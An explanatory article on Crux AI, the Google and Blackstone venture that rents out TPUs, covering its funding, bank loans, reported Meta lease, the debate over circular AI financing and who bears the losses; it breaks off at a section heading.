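# Crux AI, the Google and Blackstone venture that rents out TPUs

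## What Google and Blackstone announced, and what the venture has become

Crux AI is an American company set up to rent out computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). Its machines will use tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for training and running AI models. Google and Blackstone, a New York investment firm, announced the venture on May 18, 2026, and it has been called Crux AI since September. As of early December, it has no capacity in service, but it has a $22 billion bank loan for buying chips and a target of 500 megawatts for 2027. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is likely to rent three quarters of that capacity, according to press reports.

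Until this year, almost every company that wanted to use TPUs had to rent them from Google Cloud. Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) run most AI outside Google, sells its chips to cloud companies of every size, and renting them out has become an industry. Crux AI is an attempt to start the same kind of industry for TPUs, with investors and banks paying for the hardware.

### The agreement of May 18

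In its press release, Blackstone (2026) announced a joint venture with Google to create a new US company that would offer data center space, operations, networking and TPUs as a single rented service. Customers could still rent TPUs through Google Cloud instead.

Blackstone made an "initial commitment" of $5 billion in equity, meaning owners' money rather than borrowed money, from funds it manages for its investors. A commitment is a promise to pay in money, usually over time. Google agreed to supply TPUs and other hardware, along with software and services. Blackstone named Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who had spent more than two decades at Google, as chief executive. The venture expected to bring its first 500 megawatts online in 2027 and to grow well beyond that.

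According to the release, the capacity is expected "in 2027", so a data center that starts up in December of that year would still be on time. Several outlets wrote "by 2027", which could be taken to mean by January 1 of that year. Bisnow's *Blackstone Bets $5B On AI Cloud Venture With Google* correctly gives the date as "by the end of 2027". The release doesn't guarantee that date or set a penalty for missing it.

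Blackstone's release did not say how ownership would be divided. Bloomberg's *Google, Blackstone to Create AI Cloud Firm With In-House Chips* (2026) reported that Blackstone would become the majority owner. It also reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the total investment would be $25 billion, including borrowed money. Backlist's *Google and Blackstone plan a 500 MW TPU cloud* (2026) cited a post by the reporter Anissa Gardizy, who wrote that Google would own a minority of the equity. If Gardizy is right, Google is both a part-owner of Crux AI and its most important supplier, so some of what Crux AI pays for chips becomes revenue for one of its own shareholders.

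Press accounts have also misdescribed what the $5 billion is for. CRN's *Google-Blackstone New AI TPU Company* calls it an investment in Google, but the money goes into the new company. Campbell's *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* summarizes the plan as spending $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs. The full price must be higher, because Crux AI has since arranged to borrow more than four times that amount for the same purpose.

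### Blackstone and its data centers

Blackstone is an alternative asset manager. It invests money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals in assets other than listed shares and bonds, such as property, private companies, loans and infrastructure. It manages over $1.3 trillion and describes itself as the largest firm of its kind and the largest provider of data centers in the world.

MEXC's *Google and Blackstone form AI cloud venture backed by $5 billion* (2026) lists the two purchases behind most of that second claim: QTS, an American data center company that Blackstone bought in 2021, and AirTrunk, which it bought in 2024 and which operates mainly in Australia and Asia. Both are mainly landlords. They find land, secure a power supply, put up the building and lease it to technology companies, which bring their own computers. With Crux AI, Blackstone takes on the computers too.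 They are a different sort of asset, because a new generation of AI chips arrives every year or two, while a building with a grid connection can earn rent for decades.

Blackstone N1 (BXN1), a unit led by Jas Khaira, is behind the investment. In the release, Khaira called Google's TPUs "exactly the kind of platform BXN1 was built to back".

### TPUs and GPUs

A computer stores an AI model as a very large collection of numbers arranged in grids, and training or running the model mostly involves multiplying those grids together. Any processor can do this, and a chip designer must decide how much else the chip should be able to do.

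GPUs began as chips for drawing video game graphics. A GPU contains thousands of small programmable processors that work in parallel, so it suits any task that splits into many similar pieces, such as graphics, physics simulations, and AI. Nvidia later added special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, but the chip is still fairly general-purpose.

Google gave up much of that generality. The core of a TPU is a grid of simple units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Numbers enter at the edge of the grid and pass from one unit to the next, so the chip fetches a number from memory once and uses it many times. Fetching takes more time and energy than the arithmetic, so this reuse saves a lot of both in grid multiplication. A TPU is of little use for jobs that do not resemble grid multiplication.

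Google has been working on TPUs since 2014, according to remarks by Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, reported by Fortune (2025). The seventh generation, Ironwood, performs 4,614 trillion low-precision operations a second and has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. In April 2026 Google introduced the eighth generation in two versions. The TPU 8t is for creating AI models and the TPU 8i is for running them, which engineers call inference, according to Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026).

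Individual chips matter less than they used to because no large model fits on one. Google's engineers said in April that their software could spread one training job across more than a million TPUs, and that their data center network could connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a single fabric (The Stack, 2026). Much of what a customer pays for is this wiring and the software that manages it, without which the chips would be hard to use.

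Most AI developers have written their programs for Nvidia's tools, so a team that moves to TPUs has to adapt its code to Google's. The chips have also differed in supply. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Blackstone launch AI infrastructure joint venture* (2026) notes that TPUs had until then been available only through Google Cloud. But on April 29 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, had already told investors that Google would begin delivering TPUs to a select group of customers for use in their own data centers. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that the sales had started by July. Separately, the AI company Anthropic buys TPUs from the chip firm Broadcom and houses them with Fluidstack, a data center operator. Crux AI therefore suits customers that want TPUs from outside Google Cloud but do not want to own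 or operate them.

### Compute as a service, neoclouds and megawatts

The release describes the company's product as "compute-as-a-service", which means customers rent computing capacity that is ready to use. Someone else has bought the chips, built or leased the data center, connected the power and network, and hired staff to replace broken parts around the clock. In colocation, an older arrangement, customers rent only the space, power and cooling, and install their own machines.

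Companies that make most of their money by renting out AI chips in this way are called neoclouds. CoreWeave is the best known, and others include Nebius and Lambda. They sell a much narrower range of services than hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also host companies' email, databases and payroll. Neoclouds rent out AI chips and what is needed to use them, often on long contracts to a few large customers. In the wider cloud infrastructure market, businesses spent $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $35 billion more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited by CIO Dive.

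Nearly all neoclouds rent out Nvidia's chips. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, told The Information that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia GPUs. Crux AI has the same business model as a neocloud but rents out Google's TPUs.

The industry states the size of a project in megawatts of electric power rather than in chips, because power is often harder to get. Kurian said in the same remarks that Google had foreseen that energy and data centers would become a bottleneck alongside chips. A new grid connection can take years to arrange, and its capacity limits how many machines a site can run, whoever makes them. The figure in megawatts also still applies after the hardware is replaced. An operator can replace one generation of TPUs with the next and get more computing from the same 500 megawatts.

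A figure in megawatts is a poor measure of how much work the machines will do. Five hundred megawatts, drawn continuously for a year, is about 4.4 terawatt-hours, roughly what 400,000 American homes use. How many TPUs that supports depends on their generation and on the cooling, and Blackstone's release gives neither a chip count nor a generation. The release also doesn't specify whether the 500 megawatts covers all the power entering the sites or only the part that reaches the computers. Operators report power both ways, and the two figures can differ by a tenth of the total or more.

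### From "TPU Co." to Crux AI

For its first months, outsiders could see little of the company beyond its chief executive and a working name, TPU Co. The chief executive, Treynor Sloss, joined Google in 2003 and founded its site reliability engineering group, in which software engineers keep large services running and automate the routine work. He later led Google's global network and data center operations, and his last post there was chief programs officer, with a staff of 14,000 engineers, according to CRN. The Stack reports that he had also been in charge of turning TPUs into a commercial product.

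In late June, five weeks after the announcement, the company advertised for a chief operating officer and a chief technical officer. The advertisements indicate which work the company plans to do itself. The technical chief would oversee site reliability, hardware operations and the software platform, which most companies would split among several executives. Treynor Sloss defended the combination, writing, "Our customers don't care about our org chart." The operating chief would set up human resources, finance, procurement and other functions from scratch, relying on subcontractors at first.

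The venture launched as Crux AI on September 9 with a second senior hire, Alan Duong, who is in charge of finding and building data centers. Duong had spent more than 12 years at Meta, where he rose to vice president responsible for data center infrastructure. ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on Datacenter Dynamics, includes Duong's description of the job. He has to find sites with real access to electricity and room to expand, maintain good long-term relations with neighbors, design data centers that use power, water and materials sparingly, and work with contractors to build them safely. He is responsible for developing several gigawatts over the coming years. According to ServerNews, Crux AI hopes to reach 2 gigawatts eventually, four times the size of its first stage.

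The same report lists the kinds of building the company has in mind:

- powered shells, which are finished buildings with an electricity supply but no fittings inside
- buildings that a developer puts up to a particular tenant's specification
- modules inside colocation centers
- turnkey projects with partners
- new construction on empty land for the company's own use

ServerNews presents these as services for customers. They are also the standard ways a cloud company gets space for its own machines, and that reading fits better with a business that sells TPU computing. If it is correct, Crux AI will rent space in some of its data centers and own others.

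Google and Blackstone named hyperscalers, leading AI laboratories, governments ("sovereign customers") and large companies as customers, according to The Stack. Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds when they can't build data centers fast enough to meet their needs. The reported talks with Meta, which builds its own data centers on an enormous scale, are an example.

In mid-September Crux AI had 17 jobs open, including a data center construction manager, a head of data center operations, a lead negotiator for supplies and a vice president for capital markets. It was still looking for some of the people who would build, run and finance its capacity less than four months before 2027, the year it had promised to deliver. The company held to that target at the launch, even as 格隆汇's *谷歌黑石投资的CruxAI 数据中心项目延期* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported delays to its construction work. In November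 it repeated that it was on track.

### How a customer would use it

An AI laboratory that rents TPUs through Google Cloud deals only with Google, which owns the chips, runs the data center, writes the software and sends the bill. At Crux AI, several parties share those roles. The Meta talks reportedly concern 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years.

The laboratory signs its contract with Crux AI and pays it rent. Google earns money by selling hardware, software and services to Crux AI, and from whatever share of the profits its stake brings.

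Crux AI owns the chips. Neither Google nor Blackstone said so explicitly in May, but the later bank loan leaves little doubt. 钛媒体's *多家银行向黑石集团与谷歌母公司Alphabet提供220亿美元与芯片相关的贷款*, a Chinese report from September, describes ten banks lending $22 billion to buy TPUs, with the chips and the customers' contracts as security. A borrower can pledge only what it has, so Crux AI or a subsidiary it controls must own the chips. The laboratory only rents them, and when its three years are up, the chips stay where they are and Crux AI looks for another customer.

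Bisnow and MEXC reported in May that the partners had already picked out data centers for Crux AI, some still under construction. Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026) found that the locations had not been disclosed, and Blackstone declined to comment. QTS would be an obvious landlord because Blackstone owns it, but that is a guess. If Crux AI leases space, the landlord would normally look after the power supply and cooling, and Crux AI's staff would look after only the machines, rather than all three as they would in a building the company owned.

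If a TPU fails halfway through a laboratory's training run, Crux AI is responsible for the repair, going by the June job advertisements. Its hardware staff replace the part, and its reliability engineers keep the rest of the job running. The laboratory supplies its own model and data, and Google supplies the software that turns the laboratory's program into instructions for the chips. For TPUs, this generally means tools such as JAX, a programming library, and Pathways, a system for coordinating work across very large numbers of chips. Crux AI plans to add its own software platform, presumably for reserving machines and monitoring jobs. The public terms do not show where Google's part ends and Crux AI's begins, which would matter to a customer with a fault that is hard to trace.

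The venture's costs are mostly private. The clearest public hint is that people familiar with the Meta talks put the lease at "tens of billions of dollars", according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*. The May release doesn't include the price Crux AI pays Google per chip or any rule for allocating TPUs when supply is short. The lack of a published rule could matter a good deal to a tenant, because Google Cloud was already short of capacity in the summer, and Google has to divide its chips among its own products, its cloud customers, its direct buyers and Crux AI. Faisal (2026) notes in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* that the loan's interest rate and length are also unpublished.

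### Timeline, May to December 2026

Where an event is known only from the press, the date is that of the report.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 18 | Blackstone and Google announce the joint venture, with $5 billion of initial equity and 500 megawatts due online in 2027 | Blackstone |
| June 23–27 | The company, under the working name TPU Co., advertises for its operating and technical chiefs | The Stack |
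| July 23 | Google's direct sales of TPUs to outside customers have begun | Ghoshal |
| September 9 | The company launches as Crux AI and keeps its 2027 target | 格隆汇 |
| September 14 | Alan Duong, formerly of Meta, is head of development | ServerNews |
| September 17 | Ten banks are providing a $22 billion loan to buy TPUs | 钛媒体 |
| November 30 | Crux AI asks its banks to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion | Faisal |
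| December 2 | Meta is close to leasing about 375 megawatts for five years, with terms still under negotiation | Faisal |

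## What supporters and critics say about the deal

Most of the public argument for Crux AI comes from its founders, Google and Blackstone. Critics have mostly written about AI debt in general or about other loans that pay for TPUs, so their points apply to Crux AI only as far as the deals are similar. Trade reporters tend to describe the company as another way for Google to sell chips, which implies judging it by how many chips it helps Google sell.

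### A shortage of computing

Supporters first argue that computing capacity is scarce. In May, Kurian said the venture "helps meet growing demand for TPUs", in a statement carried by the trade publication Capacity. On Blackstone's second-quarter investor call on July 23, Michael Cyprys, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether computing capacity could become something investors buy in its own right, like property or energy (Blackstone, 2026). Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, answered that there was a global shortage of computing in general. He said a lot of money was going into new capacity, but "the dollars are not keeping up with the demand". He added that the cloud companies and AI developers he talks to would all take more if they could get it.

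According to Gray, more money won't quickly fix the shortage because some regions lack electricity, some communities have begun resisting data centers, and memory chips are scarce. He concluded that anything already built and running becomes more valuable while the shortage lasts. He gave neoclouds as an example because they can deliver computing sooner than a customer who starts building now.

On the same call, Devin Ryan of Citizens Bank asked whether new investment would earn as much as past investment, given higher prices and more competitors. In an ordinary investment boom, high returns attract builders until there is too much supply and returns fall. Gray replied that supply can't grow that quickly this time because developers need chips, power and permits, which are all hard to get. He also said that large data centers are built to order, mostly under long contracts, which prevents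 what he called the "Miami condo effect", where developers respond to rising prices by building apartments before they have found buyers.

If Gray is right, the venture's division of work makes sense. Blackstone has money, as well as sites around the world with permits and access to 15 gigawatts of electricity, which Gray said could support $200 billion of data centers. Crux AI's first 500 megawatts would need a thirtieth of that electricity, if the company uses those sites at all. Blackstone also has a large organization for developing data centers. Steve Schwarzman, its chairman and chief executive, put the total value of its data centers, including those under construction, at $185 billion, up from $130 billion at the start of the year. He expected the business to lease more than three times as much capacity in 2026 as in any earlier year.

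Google brings the chips, the software that makes them usable, and a chief executive who ran Google's data centers. It also has its own money and sites, so it could have built the same thing alone. Blackstone gives it capacity beyond what it can build itself. Jungco (2026) takes a similar view from outside the deal in *Google, Blackstone Plan $5B TPU Cloud Venture for AI Compute*, writing that AI's main bottleneck is beginning to look like "real estate with a power bill". Real estate and power are the part of the problem Blackstone knows best.

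Schwarzman called the new company "the first neocloud for TPUs" and said it could grow a good deal. According to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *AI算力投资再加码，黑石据称准备大幅提高谷歌TPU采购量*, The Information reported in September that Blackstone expected to buy far more TPUs than it had announced in May. One person familiar with the plans said the additional purchases would be several times the original amount. Blackstone declined to comment on the number.

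Some of those chips may not be for Crux AI, because Blackstone also helps finance TPUs that Anthropic rents. The only sign of expansion at Crux AI itself is a smaller one, its November request for a bigger loan that would raise its borrowing by about 30%.

Gray's argument is strongest for the next year or two. He predicted a continued shortage "at least in the near term", but the loans behind a chip purchase take longer than that to repay. His evidence also comes mainly from data centers let on long leases. When a tenant leaves one of those, the owner still has a building and a power connection, whereas Crux AI will be left with used chips.

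His point about building to order is harder to check for Crux AI. The first press report of a large tenant came more than two months after news of its bank loan. But the banks count customer contracts as part of their security, so the company may have had tenants that the press didn't know about.

Another difficulty for supporters is that the obstacles that make finished capacity valuable also hinder Crux AI, which has yet to finish any. If chips, power and permits are as hard to get as Gray says, Crux AI will benefit from the shortage only if it gets them before the shortage ends.

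### What each partner wants

The venture lets Google get paid for its chips sooner. When Google Cloud rents out a TPU, Google pays for the hardware up front and recovers the money over years of rent. If Crux AI buys the TPU instead, Blackstone's funds and the banks pay for it, and Google presumably receives its money around the time of delivery. In return, Google gives up most of the profit from renting out the chip, because Blackstone owns most of Crux AI.

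That exchange suits Google at the moment. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, while Search and related businesses grew 17% and YouTube advertising 13%. He attributed the cloud growth to demand for AI infrastructure and AI products. 李 adds that Google began counting TPU sales to outside buyers as cloud revenue this year. If that includes sales to Crux AI, they will add to a figure that investors watch closely.

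The arrangement could also reduce Google's profit if Google Cloud's shortage of capacity in the summer came from a lack of chips, because Google Cloud would have fewer TPUs to rent to its own customers, where it keeps the full profit. If the shortage came from a lack of buildings and power, Crux AI relieves it.

Blackstone's funds own its shares in Crux AI, so the funds' investors gain if the venture does well, and Blackstone normally takes part of the gain. It also earns fees from ventures like this for managing the money and for arranging deals and financing. Blackstone's transaction and advisory fees nearly doubled in the second quarter to a record $321 million, according to Michael Chae, its chief financial officer. Chae said almost every business in the firm could now supply capital to the AI industry.

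Nine of the ten largest increases in the value of Blackstone's holdings in the second quarter were related to AI, and QTS contributed more than any other investment. Gray said on the July call that buyers had become wary of software and professional services companies because nobody knows how AI will affect them. He estimated that these companies make up 30% to 40% of the private equity market.

BNN Bloomberg's *Blackstone’s profit falls as choppy market tempers investment exits* (2026) reported that Blackstone's net proceeds from selling investments fell 34% in the third quarter, to about $332 million. Its shares had dropped nearly 30% over the year, roughly in line with those of similar firms. Blackstone therefore has a strong reason to put more money into the one area where it can still invest on a very large scale and show gains. Schwarzman had also ended his remarks in July by telling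 listeners that Blackstone's stock was "on sale today". These are reasons to discount some of the enthusiasm on the firm's investor calls, but they don't make Crux AI a bad investment.

In a May talk to clients that Blackstone (2026) published, Gray called infrastructure "the best risk adjusted way for us to play" AI. Infrastructure appeals to cautious investors because its owners can collect rent whichever AI company comes out ahead. Crux AI offers less of that protection because its equipment comes from a single chip designer. If developers lose interest in TPUs, the company can't simply rent the same machines to users of Nvidia's software.

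Blackstone as a whole is better protected than Crux AI. It has invested in other neoclouds and owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Campbell reported in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch* that in August Nvidia recruited Blackstone, Apollo, Goldman Sachs and others to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases. These holdings protect Blackstone if one chip or AI company beats another, but not if demand for computing falls across the industry, because most of them would then lose value together.

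### Circular deals and where the risk goes

A deal is circular when a supplier helps fund the customers who buy its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a young cloud company. The cloud company borrows another $4 billion, partly because the chipmaker's support reassures lenders, and spends all $5 billion on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales, a fifth of which it funded itself. Its growth impresses investors, its share price rises, and it can afford to fund another customer. All of this can happen before anyone knows whether the people who use the computing will pay enough to cover the $5 billion.

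The danger is that the losses come together, even if every step in that example is legal and openly disclosed. If users pay less than expected, the cloud company misses its loan payments and its lenders take the chips. Other lenders may be selling similar chips at the same time, which lowers the price. The chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and a large customer, and if it guaranteed some of the debt, it must cover that debt while its own sales are falling.

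Crux AI shares some of these features, since its supplier is reportedly also a part-owner and most of the money for the chips is borrowed. But the announced equity comes from Blackstone's funds and the rest of the money comes from banks, so on the published terms Google isn't buying its own chips with its own money. An outside investor and ten banks reviewed the plan and chose to fund it, which is a better sign than a supplier's investment would be.

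The fullest criticism of this kind of financing concerns a different borrower. 金融界's *黑石欲再筹360亿美元押注Anthropic! AI算力“证券化”狂飙，谁为潜在的信用违约买单?* (2026) discusses Blackstone's early talks to raise at least $36 billion in debt so that Anthropic could use more TPUs, and asks in its headline who will pay if the borrowers default.

According to 金融界, an AI laboratory that pays for its own chips can order only what its cash and credit allow. Under the new method, a company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to the laboratory for years. The supplier gets its order now, and the lenders wait for revenue that the laboratory expects to earn later. 金融界 says this moves the risk of unpaid debt from the laboratory to the lenders, the chip suppliers, the cloud companies and anyone who has guaranteed the payments, but doesn't remove it.

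The amounts are large enough to matter outside the AI industry. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, estimates that debt used to finance AI chips could exceed $500 billion by 2028, according to the same article. The article, which doesn't predict a crash, says that these deals first make suppliers' orders more certain, and that the boom will last if real income is enough to cover the debts.

Supplier guarantees are already part of the market. Blackstone and Apollo arranged notes to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Rallies' *Blackstone Secures $36B Anthropic AI Credit Deal and $13.1B Asia Fund Raise*. Broadcom, which profits from selling those chips, also promised to absorb some of the loss if their residual value is lower than planned. The investors with the weakest claim on the chips receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.5% to 5.75% for the largest group, so investors are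 compensated for some of the risk. Critics object that Broadcom would have to keep its promise in a slump, when it would be least able to afford it.

Some investors have been cautious about AI projects other than Crux AI. In January, Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that Blackstone was considering investing more in an Oracle project while other investors balked at the risks.

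In October, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) described a proposed $60 billion package to buy about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs for Anthropic, three times the size of Crux AI's first stage. Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10%, when infrastructure financing costs had risen. Supporters could take the offer as evidence of how badly AI companies want TPUs. But it also means that investors want higher returns for the risk, and Crux AI has to raise money in the same market.

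Withdrawals from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence about chips. In July, Gray told analysts that requests to withdraw money from BCRED, a Blackstone credit fund, were "down materially" early in the third quarter. By September, Blackstone was describing them as still elevated, according to BNN Bloomberg. BCRED's investors may be worried about many kinds of loan, but Gray's early reading of the quarter was still too hopeful, and he was talking about a fund his own firm runs.

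Crux AI's banks have been bringing in other lenders to share the risk, and institutional investors may later replace the loan by buying investment-grade bonds, as 钛媒体 reported. Insurers would probably be interested in such bonds. Gray said in July that they want debt with a good credit rating that pays more than ordinary bonds, and Blackstone manages $290 billion for insurance clients. By the argument in 金融界, such a sale would put investors another step away from the chips. A bank that lends to Crux AI can study its contracts and hardware in detail, while an insurer that buys a small part of a large bond issue is more likely to rely on the rating.

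Supporters reasonably answer that lending always moves risk from one party to another, and that this does no harm when the people who take on the risk understand it and are paid for it. On the July call, Schwarzman acknowledged that there could be "excessive exuberance" about AI, but said Blackstone had chosen its investments carefully and, in many cases, had "meaningful downside protection". The protection he and Gray emphasize is long leases to tenants with good credit.

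A lease to Meta would fit that description. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could pay the rent even if its AI products disappointed, while an AI start-up might not be able to. That would make Crux AI's debt safer than the debt 金融界 wrote about. But this argument applies only to the capacity that such a tenant rents, and only until the lease ends.

### A sales channel for TPUs

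Reporters who cover the chip trade often treat Crux AI as part of Google's sales effort. 李 lists the venture, along with rentals and direct sales, among the ways Google is widening the market for TPUs, and says Google is building them up as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Faisal writes that a lease from Crux AI would make Meta one of Google's biggest chip customers, even though Meta would be paying rent to a company controlled by Blackstone. Bloomberg said at the outset that the venture aimed to compete with companies like CoreWeave, which built its business on Nvidia's chips. Kurian's statement also fits this view, since he mentioned demand for TPUs in particular.

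These reports imply a way to judge Crux AI, though none sets it out in full. If the company exists to widen the use of TPUs, full data centers would be weak evidence of success. In a shortage as severe as the one Gray describes, customers will rent almost any chip that works, so Crux AI could fill its data centers even if its customers would have preferred GPUs. It would do more for TPUs by attracting customers who could get Nvidia's chips but chose Google's. A customer that already rents TPUs from Google Cloud and moves to Crux AI doesn't add to the number of TPU users.

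The Meta talks show how hard this is to judge from outside. According to Faisal, Meta is also close to a separate agreement for computing capacity from Google Cloud, which could be worth tens of billions of dollars as well. Meta may be making a lasting commitment to Google's technology, or it may equally be taking capacity from anyone who has some. Knowing whether Meta is cutting its GPU orders would help, but nobody can tell that from a lease with Crux AI.

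Statements from rival sellers are hard to compare. Boroditsky, the Nebius executive, said that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia's GPUs, but Nebius is known for renting out GPUs, so a developer who wanted TPUs would have had little reason to contact it. 李 reports a claim by the head of Google Cloud that its AI chip business is more than twice the size of its nearest cloud competitor's. That compares Google with other cloud companies, so it doesn't show how close TPUs are to catching up with Nvidia, and the two statements could both be true.

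Nvidia also has access to outside financing. The $500 billion financing plan that Campbell described includes Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, one of the banks lending to Crux AI. The venture fills a gap for Google by providing an independent company with a large loan to rent out TPUs. But the same financiers will also fund GPUs, so Crux AI is unlikely to win customers through financing alone and needs lower prices, better performance or earlier delivery.

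Blackstone can answer that it can profit without Nvidia losing market share. Its funds make money if creditworthy tenants rent the capacity and keep paying, even if those tenants also rent GPUs elsewhere. If computing stays scarce, Crux AI and CoreWeave could both rent out all their capacity for years. Crux AI's owners never promised to reduce Nvidia's share, so an investor who judged the venture by that measure might pass up a profitable business.

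Critics of AI debt can argue that Crux AI may work well for Google as a sales channel but badly for everyone who paid for it. If the company struggles to find new tenants after five years, Google will already have recorded its hardware sales, and the losses will fall first on the owners and then on the lenders. Google's stake gives it some reason to care about the company's later years, but outsiders don't know the stake's size, so they can't weigh it against what Google earns from selling the hardware.

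Google's defenders could reply that suppliers often have to help their first customers. Neoclouds learned to run GPUs because there was already a large market for them, but few independent companies had comparable experience with TPUs. Someone had to open the first large TPU rental business, and Google had the most to gain from helping. This is a fair defense of a first deal, but it would be much less persuasive if Crux AI still depended on Google's help after several years, because customers would have had time to decide whether they wanted the service.

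### The questions that divide them

The three positions overlap a good deal. A supporter can accept that Google mainly wants to sell chips, and a critic can accept that computing is scarce today. They part on four questions:

- **Who would bear the losses?** Blackstone's executives point to long leases and protection against losses. Critics expect the risk to end up with lenders and guarantors.
- **Will the rent repay the chips?** A shortage keeps rents high for as long as it lasts, but the debt and the machines may both outlast it.
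- **Can Crux AI have 500 megawatts running in 2027?** Supporters say that power, chips and permits are hard to get, and the company has to get all of them within about a year.
- **Does the venture make TPUs a real alternative to Nvidia's chips?** Crux AI could fill its data centers without persuading a single customer to give up GPUs.

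## Who put up the money and who would lose it

Crux AI's owners, Blackstone's funds and Google, would lose money before its banks did, because owners are entitled only to what is left after a company has paid its lenders. Google's position is more complicated because it has also promised to pay certain bills if the party that owes them does not. Several of the amounts needed to work out how much each side is risking are still private.

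### The owners' money

Blackstone may later add to its initial $5 billion. Neither Blackstone nor Crux AI has published how much money Crux AI has received. Investment funds normally collect money from their investors when a purchase comes due, so those investors could still hold much of the $5 billion.

The banks' risk depends on the order in which equity and debt go in. If Crux AI must spend its owners' money first, the earliest chips will have little or no debt against them. If equity and debt go in together, every chip will be funded by the same mix of the two. The banks would be most exposed if they lent first and relied on Blackstone to pay in its share later. Loan contracts usually specify the order in detail, but the terms of this one are private.

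A total loss would fall mainly on the investors in Blackstone's funds. Blackstone would lose its expected fees and share of the profits, along with any of its own money it had invested alongside theirs.

In its quarterly filing (Form 10-Q) for the three months to September 30, Alphabet confirmed Gardizy's report that Google would own a minority of the venture. The filing also covers Google's contract with Crux AI and its promises to support it, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) and *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Neither account gives the size of the stake or what Google paid for it.

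Only money that reaches Crux AI protects its lenders, so it matters whether Google paid cash for its stake. Suppose Blackstone's $5 billion buys 80% of the company. If Google pays cash for the other 20% at the same price, the owners have put in $6.25 billion. If Google instead gets its shares in return for supplying chips and software on good terms, the owners have put in $5 billion, which leaves less equity to absorb losses before the banks lose money. The calculations below use $5 billion, the only equity figure either partner has published.

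### The bank loan and the request to enlarge it

The $25 billion total that Bloomberg reported in May implied about $20 billion of borrowing, or $4 for every $1 from the owners. By September the plan had grown, and the ten banks' $22 billion loan would bring the total to $27 billion. BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI* also reported the loan.

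钛媒体 named five of the ten banks: Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui, Barclays, BNP Paribas and the Bank of Nova Scotia. If all ten took equal parts, each would lend $2.2 billion. That is a lot for one bank to risk on a company with no customers in service, which helps explain why the banks were already looking for others to share the loan. Some of them will also provide a separate $1 billion revolving credit line, which Crux AI can borrow from, repay and borrow from again. This would help it pay wages, deposits and other bills due before it receives any rent.

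The customer contracts and the chips both secure the main loan. If Crux AI stops repaying it, the banks can in principle collect the customers' rent themselves or take the chips and sell them. They would probably prefer the rent, because Google's direct sales of TPUs are so new that there is hardly any market for used ones.

The 钛媒体 report mentions no guarantee of the loan by Blackstone or Google. Without a guarantee, the banks could claim only Crux AI's own assets, and neither parent would have to put in more than it had promised.

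When Crux AI asked in November to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion, it also asked more banks to join, according to Faisal. Thirteen banks would have to split a $29 billion loan equally to bring each one's share back to about $2.2 billion. Crux AI and its banks declined to comment.

Sina's *传黑石支持的Crux AI拟将芯片贷款增至290亿美元 以采购谷歌(GOOGL.US)TPU* (2026) gives the purpose of the larger loan as buying more of the chips that the company needs to grow. That could mean spending more on the first 500 megawatts or starting a second stage. The $27 billion already in place comes to $54 million a megawatt for the first 500, while Anthropic's proposed $60 billion package for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs comes to $40 million a megawatt. By that measure, Crux AI already had enough for its first stage. At these rates, another $7 billion would pay for roughly 130 to 175 megawatts more. The comparison is rough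 because the two packages may include different equipment, but it suggests that the new money would fund expansion beyond the first 500 megawatts.

If the loan grows and the equity does not, the banks will bear more of the risk. Equity would fall from 18.5% of $27 billion to 14.7% of $34 billion. The owners would have to add about $1.6 billion to keep the old proportion, and the reports of the request don't mention any new equity. The banks may accept a smaller share of equity if Meta signs its lease, because their claim on the customer contracts would then be worth more.

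Outsiders still don't know the loan's interest rate or length, how much Crux AI has borrowed so far, or who will pay for the buildings. Each percentage point of interest on $22 billion costs $220 million a year. If the loan runs longer than the customers' contracts, the banks are relying on customers that Crux AI has yet to find.

The amount borrowed so far may be small. Banks that finance equipment usually advance the money as the equipment arrives, and Crux AI had nothing in service when it asked for the increase. If so, the banks have promised a very large sum but have little at risk today, and they could lose far less than $22 billion if the project stopped early.

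The loan is for TPUs, so the halls, cooling and grid connections need other funding, which may be a great deal of money. If Crux AI leases space, the landlord pays for the building and recovers the cost through rent, but if it builds its own data centers, it will probably need funds beyond the $27 billion. Google's promises to Crux AI suggest that it will lease much of its space, since Alphabet usually gives this kind of support to data center leases.

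### What Google has at stake

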